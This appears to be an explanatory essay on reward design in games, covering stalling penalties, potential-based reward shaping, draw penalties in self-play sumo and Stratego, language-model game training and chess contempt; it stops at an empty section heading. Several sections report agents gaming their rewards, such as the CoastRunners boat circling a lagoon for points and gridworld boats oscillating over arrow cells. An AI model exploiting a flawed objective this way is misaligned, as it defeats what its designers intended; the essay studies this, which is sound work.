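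*Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020) describes a harsher change to the rewards in four games that one player can stall indefinitely by not acting: Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers. A player who stalls for several hundred frames loses the game and receives the negative reward for losing.

The size of that reward matters because a player can use a penalty that ends the game to avoid a larger loss. If the penalty for a forfeit were only 1 point, a player facing a 24-point defeat would lose less by stalling until the game ended. With the timer that restarts after each penalty, stalling does not end the game. Black and colleagues still class Tennis as zero-sum, which is correct if a forfeit gives the opponent an equal positive reward.

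Black and colleagues trained agents for these games by self-play and tested them against an opponent that moved at random. The Tennis agent moved quickly to the best spot for returning a basic serve and stayed there. They call this simple but effective, though its success may be due as much to the weak opponent as to the agent. Removing the option to stall gives an agent more chances to practise, but it does not ensure that it learns to play well.

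Both penalties add a preference for playing and losing over not playing, which the original score does not contain. That makes sense for a trainer who wants an agent to learn tennis, but it would be a mistake in a test of whether an agent can recognise a contest it should decline. Like a ban on playfun's Start button, the penalties also require someone to know each game, here well enough to tell whose turn it is to act.

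Another approach changes the learner and keeps the score as it is. Machado and colleagues suggest that in very hard games, agents may need *intrinsic motivation*, an extra reward that the agent generates for itself, for instance when it reaches unfamiliar situations. This could keep an agent playing when it does not expect to score. It treats the refusal to serve as a failure to explore, which fits the evidence from UCT that a positive score was possible. But the agent would then be maximising a total other than the game score, and the trainer would have to decide how to weigh novelty against a lost point.

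Rewarding an agent for staying in the game would make matters worse. Pong, a simpler bat-and-ball game, ends when one side has 21 points. Suppose a trainer adds 0.1 for every second the game lasts, to encourage weak agents to return the ball. An agent that loses 21–0 over five minutes then scores 30 − 21 = +9. An agent that leads 20–0 and can safely keep the ball in play gets the highest total by delaying the last point until just before the time limit, because each second adds to its reward and it can still win the point later.

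## The boat race and points awarded along the way

In the Pong example, the trainer added the extra points. Many games already award points along the way, and researchers often use that score unchanged as the reward. The AI company OpenAI did this with CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

### CoastRunners

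Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark that tested learning programs on racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its circle to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. The higher score doesn't make it a better driver than the humans, who were probably trying to win the race. A person who knew about the lagoon and cared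 only about points might have matched it.

The boat agent failed differently from the Tennis agents, which settled for 0 because they never became good enough to win more. It learned well, and its policy scored higher than the intended one on the measure OpenAI had given it. The game also worked as designed. The mistake was assuming that a high score meant a good race, which is roughly true for people because they already want to finish.

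This assumption fails in NetHack as well as in CoastRunners. NetHack is a dungeon game whose final goal is called Ascension, but the score also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2021 competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of pursuing Ascension.

Awarding points for each target only once would have ended the boat's loop, but the agent still might not have raced well, because it could have gone out of its way to collect every target. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, makes the general point that a one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate but can still change which route an agent prefers.

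### A boat race small enough to calculate

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a miniature version of the problem. In DeepMind's published code, *ai safety gridworlds*, the track is a square ring of eight cells around a wall. The boat starts in a corner, and each side of the track has an arrow in the middle. The boat loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow cell in the clockwise direction. An episode lasts 100 moves.

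A clockwise lap takes eight moves and enters four arrow cells, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. In 100 moves the boat completes twelve and a half laps and enters 50 arrow cells, for a total of 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points.

Suppose instead that the boat moves repeatedly between the first arrow and the corner before it. Moving back earns no arrow points, but each return counts as a clockwise entry. In 100 moves the boat enters an arrow cell 50 times and again scores 50. The two policies earn the same reward at every move, alternating between +2 and −1, so they also tie under discounting. No policy can do better, because no two arrows are next to each other and so at most every second move can earn arrow points.

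The environment also keeps a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. In the code, it rises by 1 for each clockwise move and falls by 1 for each counterclockwise move. An agent that sails laps scores 100, and one that goes back and forth scores 0.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both earned high reward but moved back and forth instead of racing. One possible reason is that going forward and going back are equally good on an arrow cell, while the boat completes laps only if it goes forward at all four arrows. An agent that settled each tie by a coin toss and kept to the result would race in one case out of sixteen. The miniature is milder than the original game because it rewards racing and cheating equally, whereas boats in CoastRunners scored more by staying in the lagoon.

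### Bonuses that cancel out

Trainers often have good reason to reward progress. A beginner rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance and so may learn nothing. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is usually called *reward shaping*, and it went wrong in this way long before CoastRunners. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who in 1998 taught a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

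In a simple example from Klassen's slides, an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The trainer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, so a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each round trip therefore gains 1 point, and an agent with unlimited time scores higher by never arriving. If the trainer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the round trip scores 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

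Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The trainer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives every position a score, for instance by how close it is to the goal. A move from position s to position s′ then earns, on top of the original reward, the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With this bonus, the best policies are the same as they were without it.

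The proof is a matter of adding up the bonuses. For a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with each later bonus discounted once more, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The terms between the first and last positions each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. A game of length T leaves only γ^T Φ(last position) − Φ(first position). If the game never ends, the first of these terms shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the game ends, the trainer has to make sure that the term is zero. That leaves −Φ(first position), which no policy can change because no policy controls where the game starts. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so policies keep their ranking, and one that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

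Without discounting, a loop earns a total bonus of zero because it starts and ends at the same Φ. With discounting, a loop of L moves earns (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), which is a small gain where Φ is negative. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the stronger claim that a cycle produces no shaping reward, because individual steps in it can earn bonuses. The agent still can't gain overall from these bonuses. If the discounted potential at the end of the game vanishes, the bonuses from position s onward add up to −Φ(s) whether or not the agent goes around the loop first, so lower bonuses later offset any early gain from the loop.

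Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added bonus changes the best policy in some environment, so no other form is safe if the trainer knows nothing about the environment. A trainer who does know the environment may be able to use a simpler bonus.

Leike and colleagues explain their boat race by observing that its reward is not derived from a potential. That is correct, but a potential defined on the eight cells would not have helped. A full lap brings the boat back to the cell where it started, so the lap's bonus would cancel, just as the bonus for moving back and forth would. The potential would have to depend on the distance sailed, as the hidden score does. Since distance is the point of this race, it belongs in the original reward and should not cancel.

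### The last position of the game

The cancellation leaves the term γ^T Φ(last position), which matters in any game with more than one kind of ending. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one ending is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. If the trainer applies the formula unchanged, moving to the first ending earns 1,000γ and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the ending worth 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, which covers practically every value that trainers use.

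Grześ's remedy is to set Φ to 0 at every ending. The final move then earns −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one to remove what it added.

Suppose a trainer teaches a program a game like chess, with rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discounting. To help it learn, the trainer sets Φ to 0.1 times the player's material lead, counted in pawns, so that winning a rook (worth five pawns) earns 0.5. Because material is level at the start, the program's total reward is the reward for the result plus a tenth of its final lead, unless the trainer resets Φ to zero at the end.

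| Ending | Result | Total if Φ stays in place | Total if Φ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, material level | +1 | +1.0 | +1 |
| Draw, a queen and two pawns ahead | 0 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Draw, a rook ahead | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Draw, material level | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Draw, a rook behind | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Loss, material level | −1 | −1.0 | −1 |

A program that is a rook ahead can force a draw by repetition, or give the rook back for an attack that wins with probability p and otherwise loses, with material level either way. The attack is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Under the trainer's written rules, the draw is worth 0, so the program should attack when p is above 50%. With the leftover potential, the draw is worth 0.5, so attacking earns a higher expected reward only when p is above 75%. At p = 0.6 the program takes the draw, which is the wrong choice under the written rules. For a program that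 is a rook behind and has a similar choice, the threshold drops to 25%. The draw value δ has moved from ½ to ¾ in the first position and ¼ in the second, although the code still sets a draw to 0. With a large enough lead, such as a queen and two pawns, a stalemate earns a higher reward than a win with level material.

Checking that the two players' rewards add up to zero, as is usual in self-play, would not reveal this problem, because one player's material lead is the other's deficit.

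Giving no bonus on the last move, a fix that Grześ once proposed and later withdrew, would not help either. The earlier bonuses still add up to the Φ of the position before that move, so in the example the program keeps its 0.5 for the rook. The bonus on the last move has to cancel that potential, and a bonus of zero does not.

Grześ shows that without discounting, Φ doesn't have to be 0 at the endings, as long as it has the same value at every ending. With discounting, a constant C contributes γ^T C. If C is positive, this is larger in shorter games, so it rewards finishing early.

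Designers must also choose a value for Φ when a time limit cuts off a game. Grześ sets Φ to 0 wherever training stops a game, including at a step limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the usual Φ when time runs out. Either choice can be right, depending on how the learner treats the cut-off. If it counts the game as over, as AlphaZero's training did when it scored overlong games as draws, the leftover Φ is an unearned reward. If it follows Pardo and colleagues and adds an estimate of what would have come next, the leftover Φ is needed, because an estimate learned from shaped rewards is too low by that amount.

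In games with several players, the bonus preserves the Nash equilibria, again only if the potential Φ is zero at the end of the game. Grześ gives the example of a two-player game with endings worth +10, +9 and −10 to both players, in which no equilibrium leads to the −10 ending. Giving that ending a large enough potential creates a new equilibrium in which both players head for it.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when Φ is reset and the only original reward is for reaching a goal, every finished episode that misses the goal gets the same total. In the chess-like game, a beginner that never wins would get no more for a draw when a rook ahead than for a draw with even material. The paper's method leaves Φ in place to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

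Some trainers make the same choice in competitive games. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a fighting game in which standard algorithms learned poorly from wins and losses alone, so the designers also rewarded damage dealt and penalised damage taken, and added a bonus for winning. If the weights are equal and health only ever falls, the damage terms add up to the final health lead, a potential that is never reset. A policy with a higher win rate can then earn less on average if the win bonus is too small, although the survey states that it always earns more. Suppose one fighter wins 60% of rounds by 10 points of health and loses 40% by 80 points. Its damage terms average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 80 = −26, and a bonus of B for winning and −B for losing adds 0.2B. If B is below 130, this fighter earns less than its opponent despite winning more often. Trainers of Go programs face the same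 trade-off when they reward the winning margin.

### What a learner does with the bonus

The theorem compares finished policies, so it does not guarantee that a learner will find the best one, or find it sooner. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that estimates the value of each action makes the same updates whether it receives the bonus or instead starts from estimates based on Φ. The potential is thus a first guess, which experience can correct. A good guess speeds up learning, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad one can slow it without limit and can steer exploration away from the useful parts of a game.

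Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in 160 training runs, with the conditions and statistical tests fixed in advance. Their agent saw only nearby cells and had to cross a small grid to a goal through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The theorem applies equally to the two potentials they compared, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest walkable path. On the lava task, the path-based bonus sped up learning, while the straight-line bonus made no detectable difference.

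They also tried a bonus that, like the one for the bicycle, rewarded every step closer to the goal and gave no penalty for steps away. None of the 20 runs with it learned the task. An agent can step back and forth between two cells in six actions, including turns, and if it repeats this forever, its discounted bonuses total about 2.0. The task's own reward for reaching the goal is less than 1.

The rule about endings also caused trouble. The potentials rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar set them to 0 at both endings, goal and lava. Halfway along the path, stepping into the lava therefore earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the agent gains nothing from the lava, because the bonuses add up to the same total at either ending and only the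 goal adds the task's own reward. An agent early in training hasn't learned this yet, and the straight-line bonus more than doubled the number of deaths in lava during that period.

The material bonus in the chess-like game would have a similar effect. A program that loses while a rook behind gets 0.5 back on the final move, so its reward for that move is −0.5 instead of −1. A program that wins while a rook ahead receives only 0.5 for the winning move. The totals over the whole game are correct, but a learner that gives most weight to the latest reward could take a while to learn them.

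Even with the better potential, several runs on the task with the wall got stuck in loops and never learned when the agent saw only a 5 × 5 area. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected discounting, which gives the agent a tiny bonus for standing still far from the goal. They shifted the potential so that standing still brought a penalty, but the loops remained, so something else must be at least part of the cause.

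Results from small grids may not carry over to full games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) offer evidence from an online strategy game in which two players spread armies over a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. An earlier agent, by Straka and Schmid, combined a potential-based bonus with imitation of expert games and self-play against a population of opponents. It reached the top 25 of the public ranking for two-player games.

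The new agent used no bonus and no human games. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months and beat the two best human players 189–67 and 32–18. The two agents differ in too many ways to show whether the bonus helped the earlier one, but a program can evidently reach the top without it. Beginners almost never captured a general at the normal distance, so Straka and colleagues first placed the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages. Like partial credit, easier starting positions address the shortage of reward, but they do so without changing what is rewarded.

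### When the original reward is wrong

In DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This assumes that there was an original reward for finishing quickly, which the targets distorted. In OpenAI's account, the score was the reward, and the targets had not been added to an earlier reward for finishing quickly.

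The difference affects how the reward could be repaired. Suppose OpenAI had kept the score and added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course. The best policy would still have been to circle in the lagoon, because the theorem shows that such a bonus doesn't change which policy is best, even when that policy exploits a loophole. The bonus might have led the agent around the course early in training, but a good enough learner would have ended up in the lagoon. If OpenAI had instead made the target points themselves potential-based and removed everything else, every policy would have earned the same total, and the agent would have had no reason to race. OpenAI would have needed to specify a reward for finishing before any bonus could help the agent earn it.

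Clark and Amodei suggest ways to get such an objective without writing it by hand. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to complete the course. People could rate its episodes, and Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. But they warn that such an agent could learn from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, and might assume the same where the stakes are much higher.

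## Drawn games in self-play among sumo robots, Stratego programs and language models

The boat in CoastRunners could collect points whatever the other boats did, but in self-play the opponent is learning too, and two cautious agents can settle into drawing with each other. If fighting risks a loss and keeping apart leads to a draw, agents may stop fighting before they have learned how. Even when neither agent avoids fighting, if nearly every training game is drawn, the learner has few differences in results to help it work out which moves were good.

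### Sumo wrestlers that lose by drawing

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots, some four-legged "ants" and some human-shaped, to wrestle in a round ring. A robot won by knocking its opponent to the ground or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received +1000 and the loser −1000. If neither won before time ran out, both received −1000.

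The draw value is therefore δ = (−1000 + 1000)/2000 = 0, as in the must-win game described earlier. A robot that could guarantee a draw by keeping its distance should attack if it has any chance of winning. If the reward for a draw were 0 instead of −1000, it should attack only if its chance of winning were above 50%.

Without discounting, a robot that can no longer win would have no reason to hold out, since it gets −1000 whether it survives until the end or steps out of the ring. Discounting gives it some reason, because a later penalty counts for less. At Bansal and colleagues' discount factor of 0.995, a penalty of 1000 points that is 200 steps away counts as only 367 now. With 200 steps left, an attack that settles the match at once is therefore worthwhile only if it wins more than about 32% of the time. On a scale where an immediate loss is 0 and an immediate win is 1, the draw is worth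 about 0.32, and its value falls to 0 as the time limit approaches. The robots could learn to adjust to this change because they observed how much time remained.

The penalty also stops the game from being constant-sum, because the two rewards add up to 0 when somebody wins and to −2000 after a draw. Two evenly matched robots that always drew would get −1000 each. If they instead tossed a coin and the loser walked out of the ring, each would average 0, so both have an interest in a decisive result, even a fake one. But the matches that Bansal and colleagues describe look like real fights, in which humanoids stand stably and knock opponents over with their heads. Each robot learns from its own rewards, so the method also avoids the error that comes from calculating one player's value by subtracting the other's from a fixed total.

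Draws still occurred despite the penalty. In one test, Bansal and colleagues matched four ants against one another, each trained against a different selection of past opponents. Wins and losses made up 75% to 82% of each ant's matches on average, leaving 18% to 25% as draws. For the humanoids, the same calculation gives a draw rate of 11% to 22%. Without a comparison run in which a draw gave a reward of 0, these figures can't show how many draws the penalty prevented.

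Partial credit had a clearer effect on how much the robots fought. The robots had to learn to stand before they could wrestle, so early in training they also earned points at every step for staying upright and close to the centre of the ring. These points faded to zero over the first 500 rounds of training. When Bansal and colleagues kept them in place throughout, the robots learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and they lost clearly to robots trained with the fading points. The size of the bonus helps to explain this. A humanoid got 5 points for each step it stayed upright, and at a discount of 0.995 an endless stream of these bonuses is worth 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1000, as much as an immediate win.

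### Smaller penalties for a draw

Later sumo studies penalised a draw less than a loss. In *CompetEvo*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) let the robots' bodies evolve along with their tactics. The reward was +2000 for a win, −2000 for a loss and −1000 for a draw, which puts δ at ¼. Attacking is then worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 25%, and a losing robot gains by surviving to the end. Huang and colleagues penalised draws because they thought the agents might otherwise not learn to be aggressive, but they did not report a run without the penalty.

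Huang and colleagues also discouraged a way to win without contact. In another of their games, two robots start face to face and each tries to be first to a line behind the other. Without preparatory training, an eight-legged "spider" could learn to jump over its opponent. The researchers considered this undesirable, partly because ordinary opponents could not match it, and used early rewards to keep the robots close to the ground. The jump was a good solution under the written rules, because the designers wanted the robots to fight as well as race but the reward for reaching the line did not require a fight.

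*Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses sumo to produce a small set of movements that a person can trigger with buttons. The ants receive +20 for a win, −20 for a loss and −3 if the match is still undecided after ten seconds. This gives δ = 17/40 = 0.425, so the penalty lowers the chance of winning needed to justify an attack only from 50% to 42.5%.

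Discounting makes the penalty smaller still for most of the match. The ants act 60 times a second and the discount is 0.99 per step, so the 3-point penalty counts as about 0.15 five seconds before the limit and less than 0.01 at the start. Two immediate rewards probably do more to encourage fighting. An ant earns 2 points for each unit it closes the gap to its opponent, and 2 for each unit the opponent moves closer to the edge. It loses the same points when it backs away, so it can't gain by stepping back and forth as the bicycle did by riding in circles. But these rewards aren't cancelled when the match ends. An ant that starts three units from its opponent and finishes right beside it gains up to 6 points before discounting, which is more than the 3 it loses for a draw.

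Rho and colleagues trained agents for other games too, with different draw rules.

| Study | Game | Win | Draw | Loss | Draw value δ | Both rewards added after a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Sumo | +1000 | −1000 | −1000 | 0 | −2000 |
| Huang and colleagues | Sumo | +2000 | −1000 | −2000 | 0.25 | −2000 |
| Rho and colleagues | Sumo | +20 | −3 | −20 | 0.425 | −6 |
| Rho and colleagues | Boxing | +30 | −5 | −30 | 0.417 | −10 |
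| Rho and colleagues | Air hockey | +80 | 0 | −80 | 0.5 | 0 |

The boxing rules include a fourth result, in which a humanoid boxer that falls or leaves the arena gets −3 and voids the round. A boxer that is behind just before time runs out would therefore get a higher reward by falling over than by drawing or losing 30 points. Rho and colleagues describe boxers that learned to punch, guard and lean backward, but they don't report any deliberate falls.

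The final agents generally drew more often against recent versions of themselves than against early ones. Rho and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the opponents had become more competitive. That is plausible, since evenly matched wrestlers have more trouble beating each other, but the same pattern would appear if both sides had become more cautious.

### Cautious wrestlers

The draw penalties are based on the idea that sumo agents need a push towards fighting. In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested different attitudes to risk and found that the more cautious wrestlers did better. They used the same three rewards for sumo as Huang and colleagues. Both groups built on a sumo environment from *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues,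 2017).

Their algorithm compares each result with the agent's prediction. It multiplies the difference by τ, a number between 0 and 1, if the result is better than predicted, and by 1 − τ if it is worse. At τ = ½ this is ordinary learning. At τ = 0.1, a result that is worse than predicted counts nine times as much as one that is better by the same amount.

The effect on the choice between a certain draw and an attack follows directly. On the scale from 0 to 1, an agent that expects a draw expects δ. A win exceeds this by 1 − δ and a loss falls short of it by δ, so attacking with a chance p of winning is worthwhile when

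τ p(1 − δ) > (1 − τ)(1 − p)δ.

With δ = ¼, the chance of winning above which the agent should attack rises as τ falls. It is 12.5% when τ is 0.7, 25% when τ is ½, about 44% when τ is 0.3, and 75% when τ is 0.1. At τ = ¼ the threshold is 50%, the same as for an ordinary learner that gets half a win for a draw, so enough caution in the learner cancels the penalty that the designers put into the reward.

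Jiang and colleagues trained nine agents with risk levels (τ) from 0.1 to 0.9 and had each pair play 200 games. In sumo, agents got steadily better as τ fell. The cautious ants spread their legs, lowered their bodies and stayed as still as possible, while the risk-seeking ones kept attacking. In a separate experiment, weaker agents copied stronger ones and their risk levels with small random changes, and the sumo population settled at a τ between about 0.2 and 0.4.

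In a simple volleyball game, no attitude to risk was consistently best. The agent with τ = 0.4 beat the one with τ = 0.2 in 97% of games, but the agent with τ = 0.6 was evenly matched with both. The advantage of caution in sumo therefore seems to depend on the game, since an ant that braces itself is hard to move and an attacker may lose its footing.

The scoring of the tests may also have helped the cautious ants. When Jiang and colleagues compared training methods in sumo, the two sides' win rates added up to 100%, so draws were not a separate category. Their rating system counted a tie as half a win. If the tests did the same, a draw counted for twice as much in the tests as in the training reward, which would favour defenders.

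### DeepNash and the unfinished win

In Stratego, each player sets up 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game by self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website. People can agree to a draw, but the researchers gave DeepNash no way to offer or accept one. Instead, a game counted as drawn after 2,000 moves, or after 200 consecutive moves without an attack.

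DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten the same weaker piece. The official rules allow this up to a limit, but human opponents found it annoying, and DeepNash sometimes drew games it could have won.

The repetition can be explained without a fear of losing. DeepNash's training did not discount later rewards, so repeating a threat did not reduce the reward while the win was still available. Letting the game run out did reduce it, so the learning is at least partly to blame, as it was when slack king moves turned won chess games into draws. Perolat and colleagues don't trace the cause further.

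DeepNash's developers made two changes to the finished program. The first limited pointless threats. After threatening a piece by moving back and forth three times, DeepNash could make only one more threatening move with the same two pieces in the same small area, unless its policy offered no alternative. The restriction did not apply to its opponent.

The other change, which they call *eagerness*, affects what the network receives as input. One of the inputs is a ratio r that measures how close the game is to a draw for lack of attacks. It is 0 just after an attack and 1 when the 200 moves are up. During play, Perolat and colleagues replaced it with

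r′ = 1 − (1 − r)^α,

and set α to 2. After 100 quiet moves, r is 0.5 but the network receives 0.75, as if 150 moves had passed. After 20 moves it receives 0.19 instead of 0.1, and after 180 moves 0.99 instead of 0.9. The two numbers agree at 0 and 1 and differ most in the middle.

The eagerness setting did not change the reward, the training or the real limit. It relies on the network having learned to attack more as a draw approaches, and makes it start doing so sooner. The input is wrong whether or not DeepNash is ahead, so when the program is losing, it might hold out for a draw that is further off than the ratio indicates. Perolat and colleagues do not report how many draws this setting avoided.

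DeepNash's 0% draw rate against five of its eight opponent programs does not show that it always made progress. Those five programs came from a 2012 university competition and sometimes broke the rules on repetition, so Perolat and colleagues allowed repetition in those games and discarded any drawn by endless repetition.

Long games also gave opponents a way to exploit DeepNash. It chose moves at random according to learned probabilities, which left a small chance of a clear blunder. If that chance is 0.1% per move, the chance of at least one blunder over 1,000 moves is about 63%, so an opponent could avoid attacks, make neutral moves and wait. Perolat and colleagues countered this by removing moves with a probability below 3%, both late in training and during play. An opponent who stalls may be aiming for a win, so a lower reward for draws would not necessarily discourage stalling.

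### When every game in a batch is a draw

*GameSmith* trains language models on two-player text games in the hope of improving their general reasoning. A win scores +1, a loss −1, and a draw 0 for both players. The project was designed to replace the small set of hand-written games (tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker, and a trading game) from an earlier system, SPIRAL. Another language model wrote 26 new games, and the researchers expanded the old and new games into 336 variants.

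Draws reduce the training signal. After each game, the algorithm makes the model's moves more or less likely in proportion to R − b, where R is the result and b is a *baseline*, an estimate of the result to expect from that game and seat. Suppose the model plays the same game five times from the same seat, and the baseline for each game is the average of the other four results. If the model wins once and draws four times, R − b is 1 − 0 = 1 for the win and 0 − ¼ = −¼ for each draw, so the moves from the win become more likely and the others less likely. If all five games are drawn, R − b is 0 − 0 = 0 for every game and the model learns nothing.

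A penalty for draws would not help when all five games are drawn. With draws at −½, each game gives −½ − (−½) = 0 again. Five wins would also give 0, because the algorithm learns from differences between results. A penalty matters when at least one game ends differently, because it changes how far apart the results are. If a draw scores −1, as it does on this scale in Bansal and colleagues' sumo, a single win among four draws scores 2 more than each draw, instead of 1 more when draws score 0.

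*GameSmith* uses a baseline that mixes the average of the other games with a prediction from the whole collection, so the differences from it are almost never exactly zero. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't create information. If every move leads to the same result, the adjustments are only noise that averages to zero. In the runs with this baseline, 4% to 13% of the groups of games had identical results.

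The table gives the share of drawn games in the first 20 and the last 20 of 200 training steps. The older baseline is a running average for each variant and seat.

| Model | Hand-written games, older baseline | All games, older baseline | All games, new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% → 25.0% | 5.7% → 10.9% | 7.4% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% → 30.7% | 4.2% → 15.2% | 4.3% → 14.2% |
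| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 12.7% → 29.4% | 3.4% → 10.8% | 3.6% → 11.8% |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 9.9% → 30.7% | 3.0% → 12.5% | 2.7% → 11.1% |

In the hand-written games, draws rose to between 25% and 31%. Many of these draws may result from good play, because tic-tac-toe is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If the three games came up equally often, drawing every game of tic-tac-toe would alone produce a rate of 33%. By contrast, a stronger sumo robot could have won some of the matches that the robots drew.

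Draws were much rarer on the larger collection, and the new baseline can't be the reason, because the first two columns use the same baseline. The comparison is imperfect because the models started from different points, having first learned from a larger model's play on the corresponding set of games. *GameSmith* concludes that the breadth of the collection removes the drift towards draws. The figures support a weaker claim, because with the older baseline the draw rate on the larger collection still roughly doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other three, and it was still higher at the end of training than at the start. Since the model meets each variant only a few times, it may have had less opportunity to learn how to draw.

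Qwen3-4B-Base still improved from 60.6% to 62.5% on a set of 13 reasoning benchmarks while training on the hand-written games, even though a quarter of its games were drawn by the end.

### Keeping drawish games out

*GameSmith* tries to prevent draws before training starts. According to its instructions for writing trading games, if no trade benefits both sides, rational players will never trade and every game will be a draw. Each generated game must then be able to produce a winner when the players move at random, and at least 25% of its matches between two simple score-maximising programs must have a winner.

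Most of the accepted games usually end with a winner when players move at random. The basic version does so at least 69% of the time in every family (a game and its variants), and at least 90% of the time in 26 of the 29 families. Three variants still draw in nearly every random game because random players rarely complete the pattern that decides the result. One of these variants was included in the training set.

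These tests can't show how often good players will draw. Tic-tac-toe is one of the 29 families, so random players usually produce a winner, but two perfect players always draw. To keep the signal strong, a trainer would have to measure draws again as the model improves and replace games that it has learned to draw.

Changing the set of games keeps a draw's value halfway between a win and a loss, so each game stays zero-sum and the model is still rewarded for turning a bad position into a draw. This suits *GameSmith*, which aims to improve reasoning and can replace one game with another. It wouldn't help someone training a robot to wrestle or a program to play Stratego. People who train chess programs can't replace their game either, but some have made draws less common in training by changing how the program searches for moves.

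A draw penalty keeps the rules of the game the same but changes which risks are worth taking. In sumo, the designer may want that if a dull match counts as a failure. In tic-tac-toe, the penalty would punish perfect play, because two perfect players would still draw every game. A model playing itself could avoid the penalty only if one side started making mistakes.

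## What a draw is worth to a chess engine

Chess programmers were adjusting the value of a draw by 1990. A traditional chess engine, a program that analyses positions and chooses moves, rates every position in pawns. A rating of +1 means its side is about a pawn better off, and 0 means the position is level. A draw normally counts as 0 too. *Contempt* is a setting that replaces this 0 with a number that depends on the opponent. Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* defines it so that a draw scores below zero against a weaker opponent, which makes the engine avoid draws, and above zero against a stronger one, which makes the engine seek them.

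ChessBase's *La pista* (2002), a tip for users of the engine HIARCS 8, gives the contempt setting in hundredths of a pawn. At +100 a draw counts as −1 pawn, and HIARCS will give up as much as a pawn to avoid one. At −100 a draw counts as +1, and HIARCS will accept one when it is a pawn ahead. Suppose it can either repeat moves for a draw or play on in a position it rates at −0.6. With contempt at 0 it takes the draw, because 0 is more than −0.6. With contempt at +100 it plays on, because −0.6 is more than −1.

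### Two games that contempt spoiled

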